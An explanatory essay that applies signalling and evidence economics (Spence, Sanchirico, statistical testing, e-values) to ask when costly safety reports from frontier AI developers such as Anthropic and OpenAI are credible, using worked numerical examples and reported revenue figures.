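# The credibility of costly safety evidence from AI developers

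## Who produces the evidence that an AI system is safe, and what they gain from it

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the limit of what is currently possible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the largest. Frontier developers publish a good deal of safety evidence, which is material meant to show that their systems, and their conduct in building and running them, are acceptably safe. Safety evidence is favourable if, taken at face value, it supports releasing a system or keeping it in operation.

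Most safety evidence comes from the developer. The company that trains the system usually also chooses the tests, runs them, decides which results to publish and sells the product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and warn against relying on companies "grading their own homework". The evidence may still be accurate, but a reader has to ask what the same company would have published if its system had been unsafe.

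### The forms of safety evidence

The basic evidence is the safety evaluation, which tests an AI system for abilities or tendencies that could lead to harm. Evaluators might give a model a set of software flaws and count how many it exploits, or stage a situation where it appears able to misbehave unobserved and record what it does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success in a capability test is stronger evidence than failure, because success shows the model can do at least that much, while failure may only mean the testers didn't find the way to bring the ability out.

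Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. It includes the wording of the instructions, the software tools around the model, the number of attempts and any extra training for the task. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date. It at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A company could therefore publish an accurate test result that understates what its model can do.

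Developers commonly publish their evaluation results in a system card, which accompanies a model's release and also describes the tests and safeguards. A risk report is broader, giving the developer's overall judgement of the remaining danger, and may cover several systems as well as the company's security and internal use of its models.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers have to state that conclusion and connect each result to it, whereas a system card can list results without drawing a conclusion. According to Barnett and Thiergart, safety cases often assume that a model which does not show a dangerous capability in testing probably cannot do harm with it, and that milder warning-sign capabilities will appear before the dangerous ones. They think current methods cannot establish either premise, with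 a partial exception for misuse by people, where testers only need to be better than the attackers at drawing the capability out. They consider this possible in principle but doubt that anyone achieves it now.

Developers also commission tests from outside organisations. An outsider's name makes the results more credible, but the developer still influences them. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants deeper access, it is usually under an individually negotiated contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers seldom learn the exact test conditions, or whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

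### The decisions that rest on it

A developer is the first to use the safety evidence it produces. In a prospectus filed in October 2026 for a stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It added that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. Developers can also make such decisions before a model exists. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

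In an amended filing a week later, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The threshold concerns AI dramatically speeding up progress, and meeting it would bring extra safety rules into force. Anthropic based the warning on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models, so outsiders rely on the company that set the threshold to tell them how close it is to meeting it.

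Other people act on what the developer publishes, though few of them can repeat the tests. Customers decide whether to put the system into their products, investors whether to buy shares, insurers whether to cover the risk, and policymakers whether to intervene.

### The commercial stake

Let R be the difference between what the developer earns if its audience believes the safety evidence and what it earns if they do not. For example, a release may go ahead on schedule instead of being delayed, or a customer may sign instead of waiting. No developer publishes a figure for R, but the company's total revenue, though not the same as R, gives a sense of the scale.

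Anthropic reported revenue of $16,956 million for the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $1,382 million a year earlier, in interim accounts that Rijo notes are unaudited. It also publishes a run-rate, which projects a recent pace of sales over a full year. Anthropic says this rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to about $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

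OpenAI's figures come from press reports. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story, cites one unnamed person for revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter and cautions that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the annualized figure at $50 billion in October, so earlier press reports had been wrong by about $20 billion on something as basic as a private company's sales. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

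A rough calculation relates these totals to R. If Anthropic had spent one month at a run-rate of $71 billion instead of $81 billion, it would have forgone about $830 million in sales. A month's delay would lose that much only if new models drive all of the growth, which is surely too strong an assumption, but even a tenth of it is a lot of money compared with the cost of a report. Anthropic's bills would also continue during a delay. NDTV Profit gives its total spending commitments as about $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, and many of its computing contracts oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

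Investors add to a developer's stake in this evidence. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 listing, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An earlier CBS News article, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, describes how such a valuation depends on the continued spread of a technology even though its developers acknowledge that it could cause worldwide harm.

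Developers also have reasons not to overstate the safety of their systems. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident could damage its reputation, provoke a public backlash and bring stricter regulation. A company that makes a misleading case for releasing a dangerous system may therefore suffer for it later. But Anthropic gave the same warning about incidents at other companies, which means that a careless developer would bear only part of the damage it caused. Anthropic also has a legal duty that most companies do not. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing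 AI responsibly. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this duty affects close decisions about releases.

How a developer describes its safety efforts also depends on its audience. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that reading is right, it fits a document written for prospective investors. A developer addressing a regulator might instead stress how much its precautions cost.

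### When evidence is informative

Evidence is informative when people are more likely to see it if the system is safe than if it is not, or the reverse. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the system is safe) ÷ (probability of the evidence if it is unsafe)

Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a belief, then gives the new odds that the system is safe:

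posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, where "safe" means that its underlying system or conduct is safe. The developer then issues a kind of report that 90% of safe developers and 60% of unsafe ones would issue. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so prior odds of 1 to 1 become posterior odds of 3 to 2, and the reader's confidence that the developer is safe rises from 50% to 60%.

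Counting developers gives the same answer. Of 100 safe developers, 90 issue the report, and of 100 unsafe ones, 60 do. Safe developers therefore issue 90 of the 150 reports, or 60%. A favourable report raises the reader's estimate that a developer is safe only from 50% to 60%, because so many unsafe developers can produce one too.

These probabilities have to describe what the reader sees, which is a published report of a pass rather than the pass itself, from a company that chose the test and how much effort to put into it. Let p_S be the chance that a safe system passes a given test, and p_U the chance that an unsafe one does (the false-pass rate). Suppose that with thorough elicitation, p_S is 90% and p_U is 30%. If every developer tests this way and publishes every pass, a published pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the reader's probability that the system is safe from 50% to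 75%.

Suppose instead that the developers of unsafe systems make only a half-hearted effort at elicitation, so that testing reveals less and 60% of their models pass. The ratio falls to 1.5, although the published report may read the same. A reader who thinks only half of these developers test thoroughly should use the average pass rate, 45%, which gives a ratio of 2. A tight release date can lead to weak elicitation just as bad faith can.

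Free assertions are at the bottom of the scale. If every developer, safe or unsafe, would announce that it takes safety seriously, both probabilities are 100%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may mean it, but a chief executive who privately expected to cut corners would have had the same reasons to write it that day, and writing it required almost no sacrifice. The promise's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, unless someone can later penalize the company for breaking it.

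### System, conduct and belief

Evidence from an AI developer can be informative about the system itself, the developer's conduct, or the developer's beliefs. Evidence that is informative about one of these can be almost useless for judging another.

Safety evidence can be about the system, such as a test in which a model fails to exploit software flaws, or about the company's conduct, such as records showing that it gave its testers enough time, protected the model from theft and followed its own policy. Anthropic delayed training a new model over security concerns, which is evidence about its conduct and also about what the company believed, since a company that saw no problem would have had little reason to wait.

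A developer can test diligently, sincerely conclude that its system is safe, and still be wrong because its methods missed the danger. Suppose that developers who believe their systems are safe are right 70% of the time. An expensive gesture might completely convince a reader that a particular developer is sincere, but a reader who knows nothing else about the system should still be no more than 70% confident that it is safe. Higher confidence requires evidence about the system itself, or reason to think that this developer judges safety better than most.

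### Does an expensive report deserve more belief than a cheap one?

If two safety reports reached the same favourable conclusion about similar systems, but one cost its developer $50,000 and the other $50 million, many people would put more trust in the expensive one. They would have reason to, because companies do not usually spend that much on questions they do not care about. The money can also buy skilled testers, long elicitation and outside help, all of which make a dangerous capability harder to miss. And a company that privately expected bad results might hesitate to pay so much for them.

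Others would be unimpressed, because $50 million is not much to a company of this size. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and investments it could quickly draw on, and had collected more than $1 billion in interest on its cash over the previous six months. Nine days of that interest, or about six and a half hours of the company's third-quarter revenue, would pay for the report. A developer with that much money, and that much to gain from being believed, could afford the report whether or not its system was safe.

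People disagree about whether an unsafe developer would have got the same report for the same $50 million. Those who read the expense as a sign of seriousness assume that such a developer would have had to pay more or would have found the report harder to obtain, while those who see only a large budget assume that it would have got the same result. The figure alone doesn't show which assumption is right.

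## Why a difference in cost, not cost itself, makes evidence informative

If the $50 million report costs a safe developer and an unsafe one the same, and both gain equally from being believed, then either both will buy it or neither will, so a reader cannot use it to tell them apart. The price helps the reader only if the unsafe developer would have to pay so much more that the report would not be worth buying. This reasoning comes from the economics of hiring.

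### Education as a signal

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. In his example, less able workers produce 1 unit of value and able workers produce 2. An amount y of education costs a less able worker y in money, time and effort, but costs an able worker only y/2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, so the employer can use it only as information.

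Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who studied would gain 1 in wages at a cost of 1.5, so she does not study. An able worker gains the same 1 at a cost of 0.75, so he does. Workers of different ability therefore present different evidence, which is called separation. The employer guessed that the educated applicants were the able ones and finds that they are, so the arrangement can last. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units separates the workers. Below 1, the less able would study too, and above 2, even the able would not.

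Within that range, a higher threshold only wastes money. The employer can already identify every worker at 1.1, so raising the threshold to 1.9 just makes the qualification much more expensive. Signalling can even leave all the workers worse off than if nobody could signal. If the two groups are equally large and the employer cannot tell them apart, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With signalling, less able workers earn 1, and able workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

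Now suppose that y units of education cost y for both groups. Every worker then faces the same choice and makes the same decision. Suppose again that the groups are equally large, and that the employer pays 1 to anyone with less than 0.4 units of education and 1.5 to everyone else. Getting 0.4 units costs 0.4 and raises the wage by 0.5, so everyone does it, and any applicant who didn't would be 0.1 worse off. This outcome is called pooling, and the employer learns nothing from applicants' education.

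A cost difference is therefore necessary for separation in this setting, but not sufficient. If meeting the 0.4 requirement cost able workers only 0.2, both groups would still study. Separation can also fail because no threshold of the right size exists. In Spence's example, education comes only in blocks of one or three units. Three units cost an able worker 1.5, more than the wage gain, and one unit costs a less able worker no more than she would gain.

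He also notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of job and not for others, because its cost may depend on one ability and not another. Safety reports have a similar problem. A company with good internal records can probably write a thorough report more cheaply than a disorganised one, so the report would be informative about how the company is run. But it might cost just as much to write about a dangerous model as about a harmless one.

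### When the cost depends on earlier conduct

Spence's workers cannot change their ability, but a developer can take more or less care while it builds a system. Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, adapts signalling to this situation. The regulator first announces how the fine will depend on the evidence. The firm then chooses how to behave, unseen by the regulator. Later the firm presents whatever evidence it likes at a hearing, and it will lie if lying is profitable. (Many other economic models let a firm withhold facts but not invent them.) Regulation is possible because the firm's earlier behaviour affects how much the evidence costs to produce.

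In Sanchirico's main example, complying with a regulation costs a firm $100,000. Compliance also lowers the cost of a particular presentation to the review board from $140,000 to $20,000. The regulator announces a $130,000 fine for any firm that does not make the presentation.

A firm that has complied can spend $20,000 on the presentation or pay a $130,000 fine, so it presents. Including the $100,000 it spent on compliance, its total cost is $120,000. A firm that has not complied would have to spend $140,000 on the presentation, so it pays the $130,000 fine instead. Compliance therefore saves a firm $10,000 overall, and a firm that looks ahead will comply.

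In the notation used for developers, c_S is $20,000, c_U is $140,000, and R, the gain from being believed, is the $130,000 fine the firm avoids.

The regulator could instead ask for evidence that costs $50 whether or not the firm has complied. Every firm would present it, and a firm's total cost would be $100,050 if it complied and $50 if it did not, so it would not comply. If the evidence always cost $1,000,000, no firm would present it, since paying the fine is cheaper, and the total would be $230,000 with compliance and $130,000 without. In both cases compliance costs the firm $100,000 and does not change what it spends on evidence or fines. Sanchirico proves the general result (Proposition 1) that if the cost of evidence does not vary with conduct, no schedule of fines can induce a firm to do anything except what is cheapest for it.

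Sanchirico (2000), in *Games, Information, and Evidence Production*, gives courtroom examples of why the same evidence would cost a careless party more. A careful driver's witnesses are people who happened to be there, and their stories agree because they saw the same events. A careless driver has to find people willing to lie, coach them until their stories survive cross-examination, and pay them for their time and risk. Expert witnesses cost more the further they must depart from their professional judgement. Forging a document also costs money, though the price may fall as forgery technology improves. The risk of a later perjury case adds to the expected cost of lying, so it belongs in c_U as well.

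### Informing a reader and changing conduct

Suppose the regulator raises the fine from $130,000 to $150,000. A firm that has not complied would now rather spend $140,000 on the presentation than pay the fine. It would present the same evidence as a firm that has complied, and the board could not tell them apart. The higher fine would still deter misconduct, because a firm's total cost is $120,000 if it complies and $140,000 if it does not.

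Two conditions are at work here. Evidence separates safe from unsafe parties if producing it is worthwhile only for the safe ones:

c_S < R < c_U

To find the condition for inducing good conduct, note that each party takes the cheaper of two options at the hearing. It can produce the evidence, or go without and lose R. A safe party therefore loses min(c_S, R), the smaller of the two amounts, and an unsafe party loses min(c_U, R). Good conduct pays if the difference is greater than what the conduct costs:

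min(c_U, R) − min(c_S, R) > cost of good conduct

With Sanchirico's original fine, the left side is $130,000 − $20,000 = $110,000, which exceeds $100,000. With the higher fine, it is $140,000 − $20,000 = $120,000. No fine can raise it above $120,000, because a non-compliant firm can always buy the evidence for $140,000. The cost difference, c_U − c_S, therefore limits the cost of the precautions this evidence can induce. If c_U and c_S are equal, the left side is zero at any fine.

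Applying both conditions to Sanchirico's costs shows how the result changes with R.

| R, the fine avoided | A firm that complied | A firm that did not comply | Does the evidence tell them apart? | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $20,000 | Pays the fine | Pays the fine | No | No |
| $20,000 to $120,000 | Presents | Pays the fine | Yes | No |
| $120,000 to $140,000 | Presents | Pays the fine | Yes | Yes |
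| Above $140,000 | Presents | Presents | No | Yes |

With a fine of $110,000, for example, a board could identify any firms that complied for their own reasons, but the fine would not persuade a reluctant firm to comply.

If all firms are identical, they all comply under the $150,000 fine, and the regulator knows this because it designed the fine to have that effect, not because of the evidence. Sanchirico therefore adds a variant in which compliance costs some firms $100,000 and others $125,000, and the regulator cannot tell which are which. Every firm still presents the evidence under this fine, and complying would save each of them $120,000 in evidence costs. The firms with the lower compliance cost therefore comply and the others do not. If 60% of firms have the lower cost, the regulator should be 60% confident that a given firm has complied both before and after seeing the evidence,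 so the likelihood ratio is 1.

In this variant a fine of $130,000 would work better. Compliance would then save a firm $110,000 at the hearing, which is still enough to make compliance worthwhile for the low-cost firms but not for the others. Firms that did not comply would now pay the fine instead of presenting the evidence, so the regulator could tell which firms had complied.

Sanchirico's Proposition 2 generalises the pooling case. If the range of available evidence is rich enough, a regulator can induce any conduct through a schedule under which the firm presents the same evidence whatever it has done. This is demanding, because for every possible pattern of costs across conduct and circumstances, some evidence must have that pattern. He notes that weaker requirements would do.

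Pooling can be acceptable to a regulator that only wants firms to take care, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide today whether to rely on an existing system. A customer reading a developer's safety report needs the first of the two conditions, c_S < R < c_U, to hold, and R may be very large. On the rough calculation made earlier, a tenth of the sales that Anthropic might lose in a month's delay is $83 million. For illustration, let R be that amount, and let a favourable report cost a safe developer $50 million. If an unsafe developer could get the same report for $70 million, both would buy it, even though the unsafe one would pay 40% more. If the report cost the unsafe developer $100 million, only the safe developer would buy it.

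The evidence can also stop being informative even if its cost stays the same. If R doubled to $166 million as the company's sales grew, a developer with an unsafe system would find the $100 million report worth buying too. Sanchirico makes a similar point about courts, which must weigh the cost of forging evidence against how much the party has at stake. He finds that evidence generally has to cost more when a party stands to gain or lose more depending on what it has done.

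### Why unforgeable evidence is rarely the cheapest choice

Sanchirico argues on grounds of cost against demanding evidence that nobody could fake, even though such evidence would easily satisfy both conditions. He compares his $20,000 presentation with one that would cost a compliant firm $20,001 and a non-compliant firm $140 trillion. With a suitable fine, either would induce compliance. The second is practically impossible to forge, but the extra protection achieves nothing and costs every honest firm another dollar.

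In practice, the extra cost is usually much more than a dollar, because people make evidence harder to fake by asking for more of it. Suppose that one document costs a compliant firm $10,000 and a non-compliant firm $100,000. The difference of $90,000 is too small to induce compliance that costs $100,000, whatever the fine. Requiring two such documents raises the difference to $180,000, which is enough, but doubles the compliant firm's cost to $20,000. A third would raise that cost to $30,000 and achieve nothing more. Sanchirico compares this with an office that issues driving licences. If the office demanded several witnesses and a DNA test as well as a passport and an old licence, it would make the process harder for both impostors and legitimate applicants.

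The logic of signalling doesn't require the two costs to rise together. As he acknowledges, there might be evidence that costs an honest firm $2 and a dishonest one $140 trillion. Anyone who found such evidence should use it.

His Proposition 3 limits how hard to forge the evidence needs to be. If the regulator induces the conduct it wants as cheaply as possible, then for any evidence a firm presents, there is at least one other combination of conduct and luck in which the same evidence would cost only a limited amount more. That limit is the extra cost of the required conduct divided by the probability of the circumstance in which the firm presents the evidence. In the main example luck plays no part, so the limit is $100,000, and even a gap of $120,000 is wider than necessary. The proof assumes that a firm can always trim a presentation slightly, for example by preparing a witness for one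 minute less. As long as the gap is wider than necessary, the regulator can accept the trimmed version, which saves honest firms some money and still induces the conduct.

This result depends on the regulator knowing the costs exactly. A regulator unsure whether forgery would cost $140,000 or $90,000 would have good reason to pay for a margin of safety. The case for a margin seems strong for frontier AI, where an accident could be very serious and nobody knows c_U precisely.

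Learning something about the firms can also be cheaper than learning nothing. If a scheme leads a firm to present the same evidence in every circumstance, the regulator can lower the fine to just below what that evidence costs in the circumstance where it costs most. In that circumstance, the firm will then pay the fine instead. This leaves the firm hardly better or worse off, so its incentive to behave well is practically unchanged. But the state now receives the money the firm would otherwise have spent preparing its case, and the regulator learns, as a by-product, whether the firm was in that circumstance. The $130,000 fine in the variant with two kinds of firm has the same advantage over the $150,000 one.

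The saving does not usually justify distinguishing every circumstance. Sanchirico's Proposition 4 covers the case where each piece of evidence has a basic cost, multiplied by a factor that depends on the firm's circumstances. The cheapest scheme then uses at most as many different pieces of evidence as there are possible actions. If a firm can choose between two levels of care and there are ten possible chance outcomes, there are twenty circumstances, but the scheme uses at most two different pieces of evidence. A given piece of evidence need not correspond to a particular level of care.

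Proposition 5 concerns how much care to demand. If the evidence stays the same, a firm that has taken more care can expect to produce it more cheaply, so stricter requirements can reduce the cost of enforcement. The overall effect also depends on whether the regulator has to switch to different evidence, which can raise or lower that cost.

An example in Sanchirico's appendix shows how large the effect can be. Low, medium and high care cost a firm 0, 4 and 10. One piece of evidence costs 20, 10 or 0 to produce after low, medium or high care, and another costs 25, 20 or 15. If the regulator requires the cheaper evidence, the firm's total costs are 20, 14 and 10, so it chooses high care and spends nothing on evidence. The regulator cannot use this evidence to induce medium care, because high care would always be the better choice for the firm. It has to require the more expensive evidence,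 which makes the totals 25, 24 and 25, so the firm chooses medium care and spends 20 on evidence. Sanchirico concludes that once enforcement costs are counted, it will often be best to demand more care than would otherwise be worthwhile.

### Honest evidence can be cheap

The safe party's cost does not need to be high. The condition c_S < R < c_U holds even when c_S is zero, provided that c_U is greater than R.

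Biologists have debated the same point about animals. In the 1970s Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that a signal such as a peacock's tail is reliable because it burdens the animal that carries it. Later game-theoretic models showed that an honest animal need not bear a high cost, because the cost that a cheat would face keeps the signal reliable. Suppose that strong birds in some species have a dark patch of feathers that takes little energy to grow, and that rivals attack any bird with the patch that turns out to be weak. Displaying the patch would then cost a strong bird almost nothing but leave a weak one badly hurt. An observer who looked only at honest birds would see a low-cost signal and might wrongly conclude that it was unreliable.

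The benefit of a signal can also differ between senders. In models of begging, a hungry chick and a well-fed one may spend the same energy calling to their parents, but the hungry chick gains more from a meal, so the calls can still indicate hunger. The conditions above assume that this benefit, R, is the same for everyone. If a report costs any developer $50 million and being believed brings in $80 million, a safe developer buys the report. An unsafe developer does not if it expects to lose $40 million of that $80 million to a later accident, because the remaining $40 million is less than the report costs. Counting the expected loss as part of the unsafe developer's production cost instead makes c_U $90 million and leaves the condition unchanged. Either way, the report distinguishes the two only if the unsafe developer expects the accident and expects to bear the loss itself.

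In the extreme case, the wrong party cannot produce the evidence at all. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, contrast Spence's approach with such hard evidence, which establishes a fact whatever the presenter's motives. In their example, a person can prove that she plays the piano by playing a sonata, but banging on the keys does not prove that she can't, since a pianist can do that too. The same asymmetry is behind Barnett and Thiergart's point that an AI model's success in a capability test is stronger evidence than its failure. A developer that wants to show that its model cannot do something dangerous faces the same problem as a person trying to prove that she cannot play.

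Most real evidence is probably somewhere between a free assertion and a proof that can't be faked. Kartik and Tercieux's *Implementation with Evidence* allows for this by treating such proof, or "hard information", as one case of a broader class of evidence. Evidence in this class costs different amounts in different states of the world, but it need not be prohibitively expensive in any of them.

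A uniform fee can sometimes be useful. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, study a sender who decides how to gather evidence and can then pay a third party to certify it. They find that the receiver prefers certification to have some positive cost. This is consistent with Sanchirico's $50 case, where the evidence is already available for any firm to present. Whitmeyer and Zhang's sender chooses what evidence to gather, so a fee can affect that choice as well as the decision to disclose.

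### What the regulator and the firm must know

Sanchirico assumes that the regulator commits in advance. The assumption matters most when firms pool. Once firms have complied, each still has to spend $20,000 on a hearing from which the regulator will learn nothing, so the regulator may be tempted to cancel it. A firm that expects a cancellation has no reason to comply. Sanchirico thinks the assumption is realistic because statutes and precedents largely fix the rewards and penalties in advance.

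Related papers reach different conclusions about how much commitment matters. In Preusser's *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (2022), a decision-maker must accept or reject a proposal from someone who always wants it accepted and can influence its quality at a cost. Without commitment, the decision-maker typically does no better than by deciding without information. The best commitment sometimes requires rejecting proposals that it would be better to accept, and accepting ones that it would be better to reject. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2017) identifies a class of problems in which commitment is unnecessary. The proposal's quality is verifiable in Preusser's model, whereas Sanchirico's regulator never observes conduct directly, so neither result carries over to Sanchirico's case without further work.

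Many readers of a developer's safety evidence, such as customers and investors, cannot commit in advance to how they will respond to it. They usually act on what seems true at the time. Unless a regulator or contract backs the evidence, they have to rely on separation.

The regulator must also know how the cost of evidence depends on conduct. Sanchirico argues that this statistical knowledge is easier to get than knowledge of what a particular firm did. A regulator can ask every firm in an industry what evidence costs, and each firm knows that its answer is only one of many and may never affect the firm itself. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build it and each would expect its answers to shape the rules it later had to follow.

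A regulator that misjudges these costs may not notice that firms aren't complying. Suppose it believes that a non-compliant firm would have to pay $140,000 to present the evidence, but new technology has reduced the cost to $90,000. Compliance now saves a firm at most $70,000, so no firm complies. Every firm still presents the evidence, as the regulator expected compliant firms to do, so the regulator sees nothing unusual.

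Even when a difference in cost makes evidence informative, the cost to honest parties can deter them from taking part. *Costly Evidence Production and the Limits of Verifiability* (Bull, 2008) studies contracts between parties who both know the facts but may have to prove them to a court. The cost of evidence affects whether they disclose it and whether they sign the contract in the first place, which sometimes prevents an efficient outcome and sometimes helps to produce one. For example, a supplier that expects to make $15,000 from a contract and spend $20,000 proving that it performed will refuse the work, even if it would have done it well. An earlier working paper with the same title (Bull, 2006) also examines how redundant documents, which look wasteful, can widen the range of contracts that a court can enforce. A court's ability to verify facts therefore depends partly on how much the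 parties will pay to prove them.

Sanchirico's firm knows whether it has complied before it decides what to present, but a developer may not know whether its system is safe, even though it knows how much it spent on safety work. Suppose a firm facing the $130,000 fine is unsure whether it has complied. It starts preparing the presentation, which will cost $20,000 in total if it has complied and $140,000 if it has not. After spending $20,000, it finds that the work isn't finished, so it must be non-compliant. If the money already spent counts towards the total, finishing costs only another $120,000, which is less than the fine, so the firm carries on. Had it known at the start that it was non-compliant, it would have paid the fine. Because it didn't know, it presents the same evidence as a compliant firm, even though R still lies between c_S and c_U.

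## When a fixed-price test deters developers of unsafe systems

In Sanchirico's example, evidence that costs every firm $50 does nothing to discourage misconduct. A safety test with one price for everyone can still deter developers of unsafe systems, because a developer that pays for the test can fail it. If unsafe systems fail more often, their developers should expect to pay more for each pass, even though each attempt costs everyone the same.

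### The expected cost of a pass

Let C be the price of one attempt. A developer whose system has a chance p of passing needs 1/p attempts on average to get a pass, so a system with a 5% chance needs 20. The expected outlay per pass is therefore:

c_S = C / p_S for a safe system

c_U = C / p_U for an unsafe system

Evidence separates safe from unsafe developers when c_S < R < c_U. Putting these costs into that condition and rearranging gives:

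p_U × R < C < p_S × R

A developer that makes only one attempt faces the same condition. It pays C and gains R with probability p, so it expects to make p × R − C. The deterrence condition is p_U × R ≤ C, which means the developer of an unsafe system cannot expect to profit from the test. The developer of a safe system will take the test only if p_S × R > C.

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows how a regulator that approves new products can deter applicants with poor ones. The regulator commits in advance to a test whose false-pass rate equals C/R, the cost of a trial divided by the applicant's benefit from approval. Tetenov puts this rate at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes a drug's approval. That implies approval is worth between six and seven times the cost of the trial.

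### A $10 million drug trial

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which companies know whether their drugs work but the regulator does not. A trial costs $10 million. It passes 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones, so a pass costs an average of $12.5 million for an effective drug and $200 million for an ineffective one.

Suppose approval is worth $100 million. A company with an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval, worth $5 million on average, but the trial costs $10 million. The company would expect to lose $5 million, so it does not apply, and every approved drug is effective.

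If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million, so it applies. Suppose also that ineffective drugs are 20 times as common as effective ones. For every 100 effective drugs there are 2,000 ineffective ones, and 80 of the effective drugs and 100 of the ineffective ones pass the trial, so about 56% of the approved drugs are ineffective.

The trial is equally accurate and equally expensive in both cases, but a pass is much more informative when approval is worth $100 million than when it is worth $1 billion. At $1 billion, every company applies, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. At $100 million, companies with ineffective drugs never apply, so any drug that passes is effective. Readers therefore need to know R, the value of approval, as well as the details of the trial, to judge how much to believe the result.

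The regulator can restore deterrence by making the test stricter. If only 0.5% of ineffective drugs pass, a company with such a drug again expects to lose $5 million, even with $1 billion at stake. But a stricter test usually fails more good products too. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) simulates a test for AI models in which C is 15% of R. When the false-pass rate is too low, even compliant models have less than a 15% chance of passing, so nobody applies.

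Bates and colleagues also compare three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, assuming that a company spends $50 million on its final trials. The company would expect to profit from testing a known placebo if approval were worth more than $50 million divided by the chance that a placebo passes.

| Requirement for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Testing a placebo pays if approval is worth more than |
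|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| Success in one trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | About $1 billion |

A typical drug earns $1 billion to $10 billion if approved, according to the paper, so the two-trial requirement deters companies from seeking approval for placebos, except in the rare case where a drug would earn about $100 billion. The loosest rule is weaker than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out other deterrents, such as lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs.

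### Rewards that an unsafe applicant cannot profit from

A regulator could also keep the test as it is and limit the profit from passing it. If 5% of ineffective drugs pass the $10 million trial, and the regulator caps the profit from an approved drug at $200 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect at best to break even.

Bates and colleagues extend this idea to tests with more than two results by using e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a test statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the product is ineffective, or that the system is unsafe. Suppose an applicant pays C to take the test, and the regulator caps the applicant's reward at C times the e-value. An applicant with an unsafe system can then expect to get back at most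 C, so it can't expect to make a profit.

The likelihood ratio is one kind of e-value. The table below uses invented figures for a $10 million safety test with three possible results.

| Result | Chance if unsafe | Chance if safe | E-value | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | $1.25 million |
| Good | 15% | 40% | 2.67 | $26.7 million |
| Excellent | 5% | 50% | 10 | $100 million |

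If the developer can earn the maximum reward each time, an unsafe system brings in $1 million + $4 million + $5 million = $10 million on average, which just covers the price of the test. A safe system brings in about $61 million.

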